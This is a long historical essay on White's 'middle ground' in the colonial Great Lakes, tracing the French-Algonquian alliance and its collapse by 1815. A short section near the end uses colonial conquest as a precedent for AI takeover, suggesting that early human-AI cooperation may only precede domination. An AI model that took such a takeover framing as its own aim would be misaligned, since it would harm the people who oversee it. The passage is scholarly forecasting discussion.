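# Long periods of accommodation before colonial domination, and what they imply about early cooperation with AI

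## What historians mean by a middle ground

In several parts of the world, Europeans spent decades or centuries trading with, marrying into and fighting alongside peoples whom they later ruled. The best-known study of such a period is the historian Richard White's, on the Great Lakes region of North America, where French traders, priests and officials lived among Native villagers from the middle of the seventeenth century. White called what they built there a "middle ground", and historians of other continents have since borrowed the phrase. Writers on artificial intelligence have also begun to cite colonial history as a precedent for what may happen between humans and more capable machines. Whether it is a sound precedent depends a good deal on how one defines a middle ground.

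In *The Middle Ground*, White (1991) describes how Native peoples and Europeans worked out ways of dealing with each other that neither had brought along. Over much of the colonial world, and often for a long time, Europeans "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them", because they needed them as allies, trading partners, sexual partners and neighbours. Historians had long told two other stories, one in which Europeans conquer Native peoples, who then vanish or assimilate, and one in which a battered Native culture survives everything that Europeans do to it. White accepts that some peoples did disappear and others did persist, but he objects that both stories leave out what the two sides made together. He also warns against romanticizing the middle ground, which could be violent and sometimes horrifying.

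### A region, a process and a phase

The phrase has three uses, and readers slide between them easily.

As a region, the middle ground is the *pays d'en haut*, or "upper country," the land upriver from Montreal and beyond the Huron country. It included the Great Lakes and extended west to the Mississippi and south to the Ohio. White calls its inhabitants Algonquians, after the dominant language group, but admits that the label is rough, since the Huron-Petuns and the Winnebagos spoke languages from other families. Many of the region's people were refugees from Iroquois attacks. Their villages usually mixed several tribes, and they came to share an identity as "children" of Onontio, their name for the French governor.

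The middle ground, as a process, is what White calls creative misunderstanding. Someone who wants the cooperation of foreigners he cannot force appeals to what he thinks their values are, and he is often wrong. If the foreigners accept the appeal anyway, with repetition it becomes a practice that both sides expect. For example, the historian Cameron Blevins notes in a summary of the book that after a killing, Europeans would sometimes "cover" the death with gifts, following Native custom, while Native people would sometimes let an individual killer be punished, as Europeans wanted. White insists that this is more than compromise, which can leave each side's customs unchanged. People in the upper country assembled new rituals, offices and rules from both cultures, and these belonged wholly to neither.

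The process can occur without creating a lasting region where it shapes relations. White (2006), in *Creative Misunderstandings and New Understandings*, describes Henri de Bourgmont, a French officer who deserted after violence broke out under his command at Detroit in 1706. Bourgmont married among the Missouri people, learned their country better than any other Frenchman, and so returned to French service. In 1723 he was trying to extend the French alliance westward with the methods of the upper country: the calumet (a ceremonial pipe), councils, and the language of French fathers and Native children. This worked for a while, and he mediated a peace on the Great Plains. But the plains had no missions, garrisons, licensed traders or memory of shared victories. When Bourgmont went home to France, the peace collapsed, the French abandoned his fort, and the Apache resumed their long retreat.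 White concludes that the process is common, but that spaces where it becomes the basis of relations between peoples are probably less common.

In one sense, the middle ground is a phase, a period that ended. White's subtitle dates it from 1650 to 1815, and he describes his narrative as almost circular, with two peoples meeting as aliens, building a common world, and losing it when Americans succeed in making Indians alien again. Adelman and Aron describe a similar sequence across a wider area in *From Borderlands to Borders*. They argue that rivalry among Britain, France and Spain let Native peoples in the Great Lakes, the lower Missouri Valley and the greater Rio Grande region deflect colonial powers from their original projects. When nation-states with fixed borders replaced competing empires and their contested zones, inclusive relations gave way to more exclusive occupation. Anyone who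 asks how long accommodation lasted, or what followed it, is using the phrase in this sense. But when White later clarified his term, he distinguished only the process and the region, so the rules for dating a phase have to come from elsewhere.

### White's conditions

In his 2006 essay, White listed the conditions necessary for such a space to form. The two sides must be roughly equal in power. Each must need the other, or at least want something the other has. Neither can be strong enough to make the other change by force. In the preface to the 2011 edition of the book, he added another condition at the head of the list, a confrontation between imperial or state regimes and "non-state forms of social organization".

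Student summaries often paraphrase that last element as weak state authority; Cameron Blevins, for example, writes "nonfunctioning or weak state authority". The paraphrase is handy but a little misleading, because France under Louis XIV had a formidable state that lacked reach. White describes an imperialism that "weakens at its periphery", where people at the centre have their hands on the levers but the cables running outward have frayed or snapped. Officials could use only some of France's power a thousand miles from Quebec, and that amount can change without any change in the state itself.

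Mutual need explains why two peoples who cannot coerce each other deal with each other at all. Without it, they would probably avoid each other or fight intermittently. The needier or better-armed side does not just take what it wants because it cannot compel the other. If it could, it would have little reason to learn the other side's rituals. White calls these elements necessary but does not claim that they are enough, and he grants that a neighbouring frontier such as Pennsylvania could fail to produce a middle ground.

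### Making the terms observable

*Accommodation* is the adjustment of each side's conduct to the other's expectations in order to keep trade or an alliance going. White distinguishes it from acculturation, in which a dominant group can largely dictate how a subordinate one behaves. To compare regions, historians can therefore check the records for change on both sides. A governor who budgets for gifts he thinks wasteful is accommodating, and so are villagers who hand over a killer they would rather have ransomed. If only one side changes its conduct, the term does not apply, even if their meetings are polite.

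*Mutual dependence* means that each side has something the other needs and could withhold it. Ordinary trade is poor evidence of this, because people buy many things they could do without. Interruptions are better evidence. When a war or quarrel stops the supply of cloth, gunpowder, furs or warriors, a historian can ask who suffers, who tries to restore it, and what they give up to do so.

*Power balance* is harder to judge, since it depends on the force each side can deliver where they meet and the harm it can do by leaving or changing allies. Total population and armament are a bad guide, because by those measures no village confederacy was ever a match for France. Historians also disagree about how to read the surviving evidence. Gilles Havard, a historian of New France, sees the gifts and mediation of French officials as means of mastering their allies. White replies in his 2011 preface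 that the forms of mediation were largely Native, that officials found the work slow, costly and exasperating, and that French influence shrank whenever a governor used force instead. Gifts can't settle this, because patrons and supplicants both give them. What the allies did when the French demanded something they disliked is better evidence. If they regularly refused and kept the alliance, White's account is closer to the truth.

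According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination*, theorists broadly agree that domination is an unconstrained and unjust imbalance of power that lets some control others or the conditions in which others act. A historian can look for the control and argue separately about whether it was unjust. In colonial history, control is easiest to see in whether a people can decline to sell territory, which side tries a killing when the killer and victim come from different groups, and who needs whose permission to travel or settle. One side dominates when it can set the terms on these matters and the other cannot refuse them.

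That wording depends on what a side *can* do, and philosophers dispute whether unused power counts as domination. Philip Pettit and other neorepublicans, who define freedom as the absence of a master, say it does. In their view, the slave of a kind or lazy master is still a slave. Their opponents imagine a Columbus who sails around the edge of the Americas, never lands, and harms nobody, and they doubt that anyone would call this European domination. The neorepublican view is more useful for dating the end of an accommodation, because it draws attention to power that the records may not show. A quiet decade might mean that the stronger side still could not impose its will, or that it already could but had not yet found a reason to, and the letters and account books might look much the same in either case. Historians usually learn that a power existed from its first successful use, so the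 dates they give for the start of domination will tend to be late.

White says the Great Lakes world finally dissolved when Indians "ceased to have the power to force whites onto the middle ground". Put as a test, accommodation has ended when one side imposes terms on land, law or movement, and those terms last even though the other side refuses or resists. After defeating France, the British tried to dictate terms, but a war forced them to return to gifts and councils. White calls his chapter on this "Pontiac and the restoration of the middle ground", after the Native war leader of the 1760s. Imposing terms once is therefore weak evidence of an ending if the side that imposed them later has to withdraw them. Accommodation can also end without European domination, since peoples can drift apart, and in some regions Native powers set the terms.

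### How the term came loose

White's phrase soon spread beyond these limits. In *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?*, the historian Philip Deloria (2006) recalls reading the book closely in 1992 and admiring it to the point of despair. Over the next few years, he found that he was using "middle ground" for any cultural dealings between whites and Indians. A mutual friend told him that White seemed rather down because everything was starting to turn into a middle ground. Deloria describes how the phrase went from meaning a specific time and place to a complex historical process, then to a general notion of human interaction, and finally to a concept with little power left in it. He partly blames the metaphor. White qualified the idea with careful definitions, but the two words by themselves suggest two parties meeting halfway.

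In Deloria's reading, a middle ground depends on a rough equivalence of power between the parties, a condition that is lost when the term is used more loosely. People who merely negotiate, perform or misread each other may not have that equivalence. He argues that taking the condition seriously severely reduces the number of places to which the concept applies. White is more relaxed. He thinks the process is common, declines to act as "chief judge in the court of the middle ground", and is happy to accept other scholars' claims to have found one. But he also remarks that a middle ground found everywhere might as well be nowhere, and he is nearly as pleased when scholars look for one and find nothing, as Henry Reynolds did in Australia.

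McGraw-Hill's classroom text *Native Americans and "the Middle Ground"* describes a cultural middle ground that characterized much of the contact between the Old and New Worlds for many decades and then gradually disappeared. It presents James Merrell's history of negotiators on the Pennsylvania frontier as a further contribution to this view of collaboration. White, however, reads Merrell's book as finding no middle ground in Pennsylvania and regarding mediation there as a failure. Whether a list of cases counts Pennsylvania as a success or a failure would therefore depend on whether it was based on the textbook or on White's preface.

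Using the term "middle ground" loosely also changes when the phase ended. White mentions, without objecting, a literary scholar who found emergent middle grounds in the boarding schools where American authorities sent Native children to assimilate them. Pupils there surely did improvise, bargain and exploit what teachers misunderstood. But if these schools contained middle grounds, the phase did not end in 1815 and may never have ended, and the question of what follows it has no answer. In a paper on comparing borderlands, the historian Mears argues more generally that a comparison has to begin with classification precise enough to show that the cases are comparable. Even careful authors are sometimes imprecise, and Mears reports that Evan Haefeli criticized Adelman and Aron for not distinguishing consistently between frontiers and borderlands.

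Deloria's suggested remedy is to analyse power before looking at misunderstanding and cultural invention. Otherwise, a historian might infer from elaborate ceremonies that power was balanced, then cite that balance as the cause of the ceremonies, which is circular. Evidence about force, need and the ability to refuse has to come from sources other than the ceremonies. Deloria remains unsure whether the process can be separated from the Great Lakes, though he ends more hopeful than he began that better accounts of power might reveal other forms of the process elsewhere.

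### The question for forecasting

The question of when a case ends also matters for arguments about AI. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* draws its cases from swift conquests by small European forces. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *What Would Power Seeking Misaligned AGI Actually Do* claims instead that powerful agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly settle into mutualism, conflict avoidance or indifference. The Great Lakes could support either view. An observer who stopped in 1740 would have recorded some ninety years of mutualism but missed the collapse that was evident by 1820. Statisticians call a case *censored* when observation stops before the outcome is known, and relations between humans and AI will be censored in this sense for as long as people are still making forecasts about them. Anyone who treats contact between unequal societies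 as a precedent for AI therefore has to decide whether a long cooperative start counts as a good outcome or as an unfinished case.

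## The French and Algonquian alliance in the Great Lakes, from its making to its collapse

Historians know how the Great Lakes alliance ended, so they can work out when each of White's conditions (a rough balance of power, mutual need, and the inability of either side to compel the other) stopped holding. The alliance grew out of a war that the French had not planned and at first barely understood.

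### Refugee villages and French traders

*Refugees*, the opening chapter of White's book, describes how the Iroquois, a league of five nations living south of Lake Ontario, attacked the peoples to their west between 1649 and the mid-1660s. They wanted beaver, the land that yielded it, and captives to replace their dead. Epidemics had already killed tens of thousands of people in the region. Because the Iroquois had guns and their opponents at first did not, the survivors fled west and clustered, hoping numbers would protect them. The Sioux stopped them from going much farther. In the 1670s, Jesuit missionaries estimated that 15,000 to 20,000 people lived at or near Green Bay, on Lake Michigan.

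These villages needed food and defence above all. Peoples who had once lived far apart shared hunting grounds and sometimes a palisade. They killed one another in quarrels and blamed each other's witchcraft for deaths from disease. When they had more room, they could have attacked strangers or moved away from them. Now both were harder, so they tried to turn strangers into kin by marrying them, exchanging gifts and smoking the calumet, a pipe ceremony that halted fighting long enough to negotiate. Nobody could order them to keep the peace. Chigabe, a chief from Lake Superior, told the French governor, "When you command, all the French obey and go to war", but said that he himself could answer only for his close relatives and allies.

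French traders wanted furs, Jesuits wanted converts, and officials in Quebec wanted allies against the Iroquois, aims that did not fit together well. Some western villagers at first received the French as manitous, beings with superhuman power who might cure the sick and bring game. They soon changed their minds. In the 1660s a Miami war chief carried the trader Nicolas Perrot into the village on his shoulders, but Perrot later wrote that Indians came to see the French as "wretched menials".

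In 1680 the Iroquois attacked again and destroyed the Great Village of the Kaskaskias, in the Illinois country. The Ottawas told the French that without protection they were already dead. French officials reasoned that if the Illinois fell, Green Bay and the Ottawas would follow, the fur trade would disappear, and Canada would face the Iroquois alone.

The French and their Algonquian allies needed each other but did not trust each other. In 1684 Governor La Barre summoned western warriors for an attack on the Iroquois, panicked when his militia fell ill, and signed a treaty that abandoned the Illinois. The French court removed him and renounced the treaty. His successor, Denonville, handed out guns and maintained more posts, but the Ottawas still expected the French to betray them. The Iroquois kept offering the Ottawas peace and cheaper English goods, and as long as the Ottawas could accept,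 the French could not dictate to them. By then all of White's conditions held. The villages and the colony each needed the other's fighters, and neither could force the other to fight.

Francis Jennings (1992), reviewing White's book, disputed this starting point. He suspected that more of the refugees had fled smallpox than had fled the Iroquois, who he thought lost about as often as they won. He called Iroquois "conquest" a diplomatic myth that a governor of New York had invented. If he is right, the villages may have needed a military protector less than White supposes, at least before 1680. The Ottawa appeal of 1681 is harder to explain away, although a French official recorded it.

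White admits that the evidence for these decades is poor. It consists of missionaries' reports, old traders' memories of their youth, and tribal traditions that collectors wrote down a century and a half later. Europeans wrote nearly all of it. White defends relying on these sources in his 2006 essay, arguing that if the French understood nothing about the people they traded, fought and slept with, a modern historian who relies mainly on French accounts can hardly claim to know better. This is a fair reply to critics who trust French letters only when the letters reveal French ignorance. But it doesn't prove that the French did understand, and Perrot is probably more reliable on what a chief did in council than on why he did it.

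### Onontio, gifts and trade

The French governor headed the alliance under the title Onontio, or "great mountain", a Mohawk rendering of the name of an early governor, Montmagny. Onontio was a father to his allies, which suited both sides because they had different ideas of fathers. White (2020), in *O middle ground*, the Portuguese translation of his second chapter, explains that the French expected fathers to command and children to obey. The Ottawas expected a father to be kind, generous and protective, and his children owed him respect, but he could not compel them. Both sides could therefore call the governor "father" in council for decades while disagreeing about what this allowed him to do.

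Acting as a father in the Algonquian sense was expensive for the French. According to *Refugees*, no agreement was binding without presents, and their value showed how much the agreement mattered. In 1685 Henry de Tonti, a French commander in the Illinois country, had to give away goods worth a thousand écus to reconcile the Miamis and the Illinois. The French channelled gifts through particular chiefs, hoping to make them able to give orders. But a chief had to give to anyone who asked, so the goods soon passed to his followers, and he gained influence but not the power to command. Similarly, the French officers and traders who acted for Onontio lost the power to command in the villages and acquired a duty to settle quarrels and supply people in need.

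Settling quarrels was the main business of the alliance. The Potawatomis had already become the most influential people at Green Bay by arbitrating their neighbours' disputes. The French took over this role with more goods, a chain of forts and missions, and letters, which let officers at distant posts act together in secret. In 1681 the intendant Duchesneau, the colony's chief civil administrator, advised that the French should mediate every dispute among the allies, however trifling. Jennings stresses that officials did this to gain power. Officials kept the allies from fighting each other in order to have them fight New France's enemies, and by the mid-eighteenth century Wyandot chiefs were denouncing the endless wars that the French demanded of them. White agrees that mediation was a source of power, and he and Jennings differ more over how far that power reached.

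Trade was part of the same relationship. French traders told the villages that only trade could bring victory over the Iroquois and the Sioux, and that the French would find other allies if a nation stopped bringing furs. This sales pitch also committed the French to defending their customers. The villagers, however, did not organize their lives around beaver. In the 1650s and 1660s they often stayed at home rather than risk meeting the Iroquois on the route to Montreal, and in 1675 Potawatomi elders stopped their young men from going trapping because they needed them against the Sioux. The historians Arthur Ray and Donald Freeman looked for a similar link between trade and alliance around Hudson Bay and did not find one. White replies in *Refugees* that the peoples there lived in hunting bands, unlike the settled farmers farther south. If he is right, his account of the fur trade applies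 to only one region.

### Marriage

Few French women reached the upper country before the 1730s. Some Algonquian women travelled with French traders for wages, sleeping with them, cooking, making clothes and cutting wood. Jesuits called this prostitution. White argues that the women were adapting an existing custom in which unmarried women accompanied hunters for a season. Formal marriage was more serious because it gave each family a claim on the other's help and protection.

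In 1694 a trader named Michel Accault wanted to marry Aramepinchieue, the seventeen-year-old daughter of the Kaskaskia chief Rouensa. Her father favoured the match because he wanted to strengthen his alliance with the French. She refused, and the Jesuit missionary Gravier supported her. Rouensa turned her out of the house, and the chiefs tried to stop services in the chapel. The French commander took the chiefs' side and denounced Gravier in public. About fifty people, nearly all women and girls, kept going to church. Aramepinchieue then offered to marry Accault if her parents would listen to Gravier. They accepted and began instruction for baptism, and Accault, whom the Jesuits had considered a libertine, went back to the church.

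The dispute divided both peoples, and each faction looked for help among the other people. In White's reading, Aramepinchieue used Catholic doctrine to defend the Algonquian principle that an unmarried woman was the mistress of her own body. She may have seen it that way too, but the story survives in Jesuit records, and the Jesuits wanted to celebrate a conversion. The parish register, which is less open to interpretation, shows that eighteen of the twenty-one children baptized at the French village of Kaskaskia between 1704 and 1713 had an Indian mother and a French father.

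### A murder on Lake Superior

Trade was dangerous for the French. In 1684, the only year with a recorded total, their own allies killed thirty-nine Frenchmen trading in the West. The French and the Algonquians had different rules for responding to killings. Among Algonquians, when an ally killed someone, the killer's group "covered" the dead with goods or "raised" them by giving the family a captive. If the killer was an enemy, the death was to be avenged by killing in return. The French executed murderers but, in principle, took no revenge for deaths in war once the battle was over.

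In 1682 or 1683, a party led by the sons of Achiganaga, a chief from the Keweenaw Peninsula on Lake Superior, killed two Frenchmen and took their goods. White is unsure of the motive, which may have been robbery or a wish to disrupt French trade with the Sioux. Daniel Greysolon Dulhut, a Frenchman active in the western trade, arrested one of the party, a Menominee man, and sent others to seize Achiganaga and his sons. The Saulteurs, an Ojibwa people, offered a calumet (a ceremonial pipe) and then slaves to replace the dead. Dulhut's envoy replied that no quantity of slaves or beaver would make him trade in his brothers' blood.

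At Michilimackinac, where Lakes Michigan and Huron meet, Dulhut called the Ottawas, Huron-Petuns and Chippewas to a council and treated it as a jury. Relatives of the accused acted as their lawyers, and the French wrote down the testimony. All of the accused except Achiganaga confessed. The elders went along with the trial, apparently believing that the French would accept gifts as compensation once the ceremony was over. Instead, Dulhut told them to execute the killers themselves. Doing so after compensation had failed would have amounted to declaring war on the Saulteurs and Menominees, and the elders were too shocked to answer.

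Dulhut decided on his own authority to execute three men. Frenchmen wintering at Keweenaw begged him to hold back, because the executed men's relatives would take revenge on them. He consulted the Frenchman who had lived longest among the lake peoples and reduced the number to two, one for each dead Frenchman. He reasoned that the Indians could not object, since a life for a life was their own practice.

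He was half right, because it was their practice with enemies. Ottawa chiefs asked him to spare the men and reminded him that they had once released an Iroquois prisoner at Onontio's request. Dulhut answered that the Iroquois had been a prisoner of war and these men were murderers. To the Ottawas, it made no sense to spare an enemy and kill an ally. Oumamens, a chief who spoke for the Saulteurs, resolved the impasse by praising Dulhut for his mercy in freeing Achiganaga and all but one of his sons, while Dulhut talked about deterrence. An hour later, with forty-eight Frenchmen behind him and four hundred warriors watching, Dulhut had the two men killed.

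The villagers then treated the executions as two more deaths to settle. The Ottawas and Huron-Petuns, on whose land the men had died, gave belts of wampum (shell beads) to the French for their dead and to the families of the executed men for theirs. Dulhut joined in by holding a feast for the Ottawa chief in whose lodge he had announced the sentence, and by giving presents to Achiganaga for the son he had just executed. Each side could therefore say it had followed its own rules, the French by punishing murderers and the villagers by giving gifts for the dead on both sides.

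The only detailed account is a letter that Dulhut wrote in April 1684. He had acted without specific authority and needed to justify himself, so he may have made the council look more orderly than it was. But he also reported that he backed down from three executions to two and gave presents afterwards, neither of which makes him look firm. White inferred what the elders expected from the trial. His inference fits their conduct, but none of them left an account.

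The effect of the executions is also hard to judge. Father Nouvel, a missionary at Green Bay, thought they had done some good, but he attributed the local peoples' wish for reconciliation to their growing fear of the Iroquois. He was himself ready to accept gifts as compensation for two mission helpers whom the Potawatomis had killed. The ritual gave both sides a way to stay allies, but Nouvel's explanation suggests that they wanted to do so because they had a common enemy. The court in France confused the affair with the killing of an Iroquois and denounced Dulhut for it.

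### The Great Peace and the quarrel at Detroit

The refugees, supported by French guns and mediation, took the war to the Iroquois. Perrot complained that they had acquired the "arrogant notion that the French cannot get along without them". In the summer of 1701, some 1,300 delegates from nearly forty nations came to Montreal to make peace. They exchanged captives and agreed to bring their quarrels to Onontio, and the Iroquois promised to stay neutral in wars between France and England. *Refugees* describes some of the detailed work this involved. Onanghisse, a Potawatomi leader, spoke for the Sauks, who wanted to compensate the French for a man they had killed, and for the Mascoutens, who wanted to make amends for robbing Perrot and trying to burn him at the stake.

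The peace was a success for French mediation, but it probably weakened the need that had created the alliance. The villagers had less to fear from the Iroquois and could move back into country they had abandoned. The French still needed warriors against the English, and they now had to keep the peace among allies who had fewer reasons to put up with each other.

Antoine de Lamothe Cadillac founded Detroit in 1701 and invited several nations to live there, promising to settle the unresolved killings between them. White blames his failure to do so for the fighting that followed. In 1706, the Ottawas heard that the Miamis and Huron-Petuns planned to attack their village, so they attacked the Miamis first. The French fired on the Ottawas and killed a young leader, and Ottawa warriors killed a French priest and a soldier. Governor Vaudreuil demanded the head of Le Pesant, the Ottawa chief whom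 other Ottawas blamed for the attack, though he knew that no Ottawa leader had the authority to deliver it.

Cadillac and the Ottawas agreed on a pretense that served them both. Le Pesant would surrender as if he were a captive given to replace the dead, and Cadillac would decide whether he lived. In September 1707 Le Pesant stepped ashore at Detroit, trembling. Cadillac called him a slave but spoke to him over a wampum belt, as he would to a nation's representative. That night Le Pesant, who was nearly seventy and notoriously fat, escaped past the sentries of the French fort. Vaudreuil did not believe the story, though he admired how it had been staged. The Miamis, to whom Cadillac had promised Le Pesant's death, were angry and soon killed both Ottawas and Frenchmen.

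Surrender followed by pardon nevertheless became customary, and in 1723 the Illinois extended it to a case in which no Indian was involved. A French storekeeper named Perillaut had killed a French soldier with his sword, and the French condemned him to death. Kaskaskia chiefs arrived with thirty warriors and a calumet. They asked why the French wanted to lose a second man because they had lost the first, and a Christian chief reminded the French that God forgives. The commander thought it unsafe to send the chiefs away with nothing, so he asked the king for a pardon, and Perillaut went free.

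### War and slavery inside the alliance

These settlements often depended on captives from somewhere else. The Saulteurs offered Dulhut slaves, and in 1707 the Ottawas brought Vaudreuil two captives to replace the dead priest. These captives had families of their own. Cadillac gave captives to the Huron-Petuns to compensate for some of their losses. Jennings credits White with showing how traders and diplomats moved Indian and African slaves around. French colonists also bought captives for their labour, and in 1709 the intendant at Quebec confirmed that owning them was legal.

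The Fox, who lived west of Green Bay, suffered most from this trade. In 1712 a large group of Fox and Mascoutens who had moved to Detroit quarreled with the other nations there, and the French commander helped those nations besiege them. The besiegers killed or captured perhaps a thousand people. A French expedition in 1716 ended in a truce, but raiding continued. In 1730 the French and their allies trapped another large group of Fox on the Illinois prairie, killed several hundred and enslaved many of the survivors. Three years later the Sauks refused to hand over Fox refugees, and the French commander at Green Bay died trying to seize them. The Sauks and Fox then moved west together.

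The historian Brett Rushforth argues that France's allies did much to keep this war going. French officials at times wanted to bring the Fox into the alliance, which would have meant new trading partners and safer routes to the west. The Illinois, Ottawas and others did not want French guns going to an enemy. They raided the Fox and gave or sold the captives to the French, which made reconciliation much harder. The Fox now had relatives in French households, and the French could not return these captives without offending the allies who had supplied them.

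White's conditions did not hold for the Fox. Their enemies outnumbered them, and the French needed those enemies more than they needed the Fox. The conditions did survive between the French and the other nations. Governors who spoke of destroying the Fox completely still depended on allied warriors to do it, and by the mid-1730s many of those warriors had had enough and were asking for mercy on the Fox's behalf. Judging the alliance only by how the French treated the Ottawas would leave out the harm it did to the Fox, whom both found it convenient to attack.

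### British victory and Pontiac's War

The alliance was already weakening when the French surrendered Canada in 1760. Blevins dates the start of its decline to the 1740s and 1750s, when British traders competed harder for its members. After the surrender, General Jeffrey Amherst, the British commander in North America, cut back on gifts and restricted supplies of gunpowder. He regarded presents as bribes that a conqueror did not have to give. People in the villages saw them as what a father owed his children, so they had good reason to take the cuts as hostile.

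With France defeated, the villagers could no longer threaten to side with one empire against the other. Amherst concluded that the British no longer needed the villagers' goodwill, and he overestimated Britain's ability to compel them. In 1763 Pontiac, an Ottawa war leader, besieged Detroit, and within weeks warriors from many nations had taken most of the smaller British posts in the region. They could not take Detroit or Fort Pitt, and no French army came to help them. Neither side could end the war by force. The British government recalled Amherst, his successors went back to giving gifts and holding councils, and Pontiac made peace in 1766.

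The British return to gifts is good evidence for White's argument, but it does not isolate the effect of the gifts, because the villages had lost their French ally at the same time. They also had other grievances, including the British soldiers who stayed in the forts after the French had left. The gifts probably mattered both for their own sake and as a sign of what the British intended.

The recovery was also partial. According to Blevins, British officials adopted the old diplomacy only to a limited degree, while people in the villages made their own arrangements over sex, prisoners, religion and witchcraft. Jennings thinks that the French method of influencing village decisions from inside worked better than British reliance on formal treaties with leaders. The British also struggled to control settlers, a problem the French had mostly escaped. In 1763 the Crown forbade settlement west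 of the Appalachians, but settlers crossed the mountains anyway, and the army could neither keep them out nor reliably punish those who killed Indians. This failure left the British with much less to offer in the father's role as mediator.

### American settlement and the end of the alliance

During the American Revolution, violence between villagers and settlers overwhelmed what remained of the middle ground. In 1782 Pennsylvania militiamen killed ninety-six Christian Delawares at the Moravian mission of Gnadenhutten, in Ohio, even though the victims had accommodated themselves to Europeans more than almost anyone else in the region.

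Mutual need ended before the balance of power did. The French had wanted furs and warriors, which the villagers could withhold. American settlers mostly wanted the villagers' land, and they could farm it only if the villagers left. The villagers could still fight, however. Britain had transferred the region to the United States in 1783 but kept Detroit and other posts, and a confederacy of nations with British supplies defeated American armies in 1790 and 1791. These victories did not restore the old kind of alliance, which suggests that the ability to resist was not enough when the Americans wanted little that the villagers were willing to give.

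The military balance shifted in 1794, when General Anthony Wayne defeated the confederacy at Fallen Timbers, in Ohio. The British garrison nearby closed its gates to the retreating warriors. In the Treaty of Greenville the next year, the defeated nations gave up most of what is now Ohio, and in 1796 the British left Detroit. Wayne told the chiefs that he was adopting them as children of the United States. This was the language of the French alliance, but it had lost its force because the nations could no longer turn to a rival power.

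The Algonquians had one more chance during the War of 1812, when the British needed warriors again. The Shawnee leader Tecumseh brought many of them into the war on the British side and died in battle in 1813. At the peace talks in 1814, Britain gave up its demand for an Indian territory between Canada and the United States. Accommodation had depended on neither side being able to dominate the other, and White treats the end of this war as the end of that condition. No rival empire would arm the villages again, and the United States could bring enough force to the region to make its terms last.

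This sequence is fairly well documented, but White's explanation of it is more open to argument. As Blevins summarizes it, backcountry settlers hated Indians, saw no need to accommodate them and came to treat them as a separate race, while a nation-state replaced the rival empires, as in Adelman and Aron's account. *How to Read the New Histories of Empire, Part 2*, a critical essay on White, argues that he objects to coercive empire and in effect recommends the subtler French kind. Readers who share this suspicion may wonder whether he credits French methods with too much of what French circumstances made possible. Jennings thinks that White also overstates Native power, and objects to his claim that villagers, rather than imperial officials, would "determine" events for a generation: "If the Indians could have determined events, the Midwest would still be tribal."

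Jennings's remark is a little unfair, since people can control events for a generation and lose control later. The doubt about French methods is better founded. French officials could be as contemptuous as any settler. In 1709 Vaudreuil opposed marriages between Frenchmen and Indian women at Detroit, saying that good should never mix with bad, and he called the children of such marriages lazy. Two years earlier he had gone along with the charade of Le Pesant's escape because he did not want to lose the Ottawas, whose trade and warriors New France needed.

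## Histories that put Native power at the centre

Vaudreuil's decision to go along with the story of Le Pesant's escape fits White's picture of a rough balance, in which each side could hurt the other and needed the other, but it fits equally well if the Ottawas were simply stronger. Several historians writing after White have argued that Native peoples were the stronger side across much of the interior, that they set the terms there until the late eighteenth century or later, and that Europeans adapted because they had no choice. These historians disagree with White partly about the damage the Iroquois wars had done to the villages, and partly about where a history of the region should begin.

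### Kinship and the reach of the French alliance

White's account begins with a shattered world that French mediators put back together with what he calls "imported imperial glue". If he is right, the people of the upper country owed much of their common identity to the French and were for some time in a poor position to dictate to anyone. Bohaker (2006), in *Nindoodemag*, disputes this, drawing on how Native leaders signed the Great Peace of 1701.

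The French text of the treaty names twenty-five Native nations and groups, but their leaders signed with thirty-eight or thirty-nine pictures, depending on how one counts. Twenty of the pictures, including a catfish, a crane, a beaver and a marten, closely resemble pictures on treaties from the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, where they clearly stand for the signer's *doodem*. A doodem is a kinship group whose members trace their descent from a single ancestor, such as the First Beaver or the First Bear. The system belonged to the Anishinaabeg, a group of peoples that includes the Odawa (the Ottawas of the French records), the Ojibwe (the Saulteurs or Chippewas) and the Potawatomi. Children took their father's doodem. Wives usually came from other families and kept their own, so people in any one village had relatives in many others. These ties affected whom people married, where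 they could travel safely and whose fishing and hunting places they could use.

Bohaker has to show that the doodems were older than the wars, since scattered refugees might have invented them to keep track of each other. Her earliest evidence is from Samuel de Champlain, who met "pike people" on the Ottawa River in 1613, a generation before White's account starts. The trader Nicolas Perrot later recorded a creation story in which the Great Hare makes human beings from the bodies of the first animals. Anishinaabe narrators told such sacred stories differently from accounts of particular events. Bohaker reasons that if the doodems had been a recent response to war, people would still have remembered how they began and would have told Perrot about it as an event. The root of the word "doodem" is also very old, though she grants that it may once have meant only a household or a group of relatives.

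Her case is strong on identity, because the villagers knew who their relatives were without help from a French governor. It is less helpful on power, because people can keep their kinship system and still lose a war, and distant relatives are most useful to people who have to flee. It also covers only some of the peoples in White's account, since the Illinois, the Miamis and the Huron-Petuns were not Anishinaabeg, and the Kaskaskias did lose their village to the Iroquois. Rebecca Kugel has since written a fuller study of kinship and politics around the Great Lakes, *Making Relatives of Them* (University of Oklahoma Press).

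White's 2006 essay appeared in the same journal issue as Bohaker's article and does not name her, but part of it bears on her method. White distrusts attempts to reconstruct the seventeenth century from the traditions of later descendants. He argues that epidemics, war and dispossession had disrupted those traditions, and that a historian who treats them as unchanged places Indians outside modern history. This is a reasonable worry about using treaties signed a century later to interpret the marks of 1701. It applies less to the evidence from Champlain and Perrot, who wrote down what people told them at the time. In his 2011 preface, White assumes that many old practices survived alongside the new ones. Doodems could be among them, although this assumption moves him some distance from the image of glue.

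Perrot saw doodem signatures on another document thirty years before the Great Peace, at a ceremony that Witgen (2007) examines in *The Rituals of Possession*. On 14 June 1671, a French envoy named Saint Lusson put up a cross and a cedar pole bearing the royal arms on a hill above the village at Sault Sainte Marie, where Lake Superior drains toward Lake Huron. He claimed all the land from Montreal to the Pacific for Louis XIV, though neither he nor the Jesuits with him knew where the Pacific was. The claim was meant mostly for other Europeans, since the English had opened trading posts on Hudson Bay the year before.

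When the Jesuit Claude Allouez explained the ceremony to the villagers, he changed its meaning. He told them that the French king had killed too many enemies to count their scalps, and that he had enough kettles to cook all their moose. The king was also Onontio's father, and Algonquians used the word "grandfather" for the spirit beings who controlled game. Allouez was therefore offering his listeners a powerful relative with plenty of goods, and hardly presented the ceremony as a transfer of land to France.

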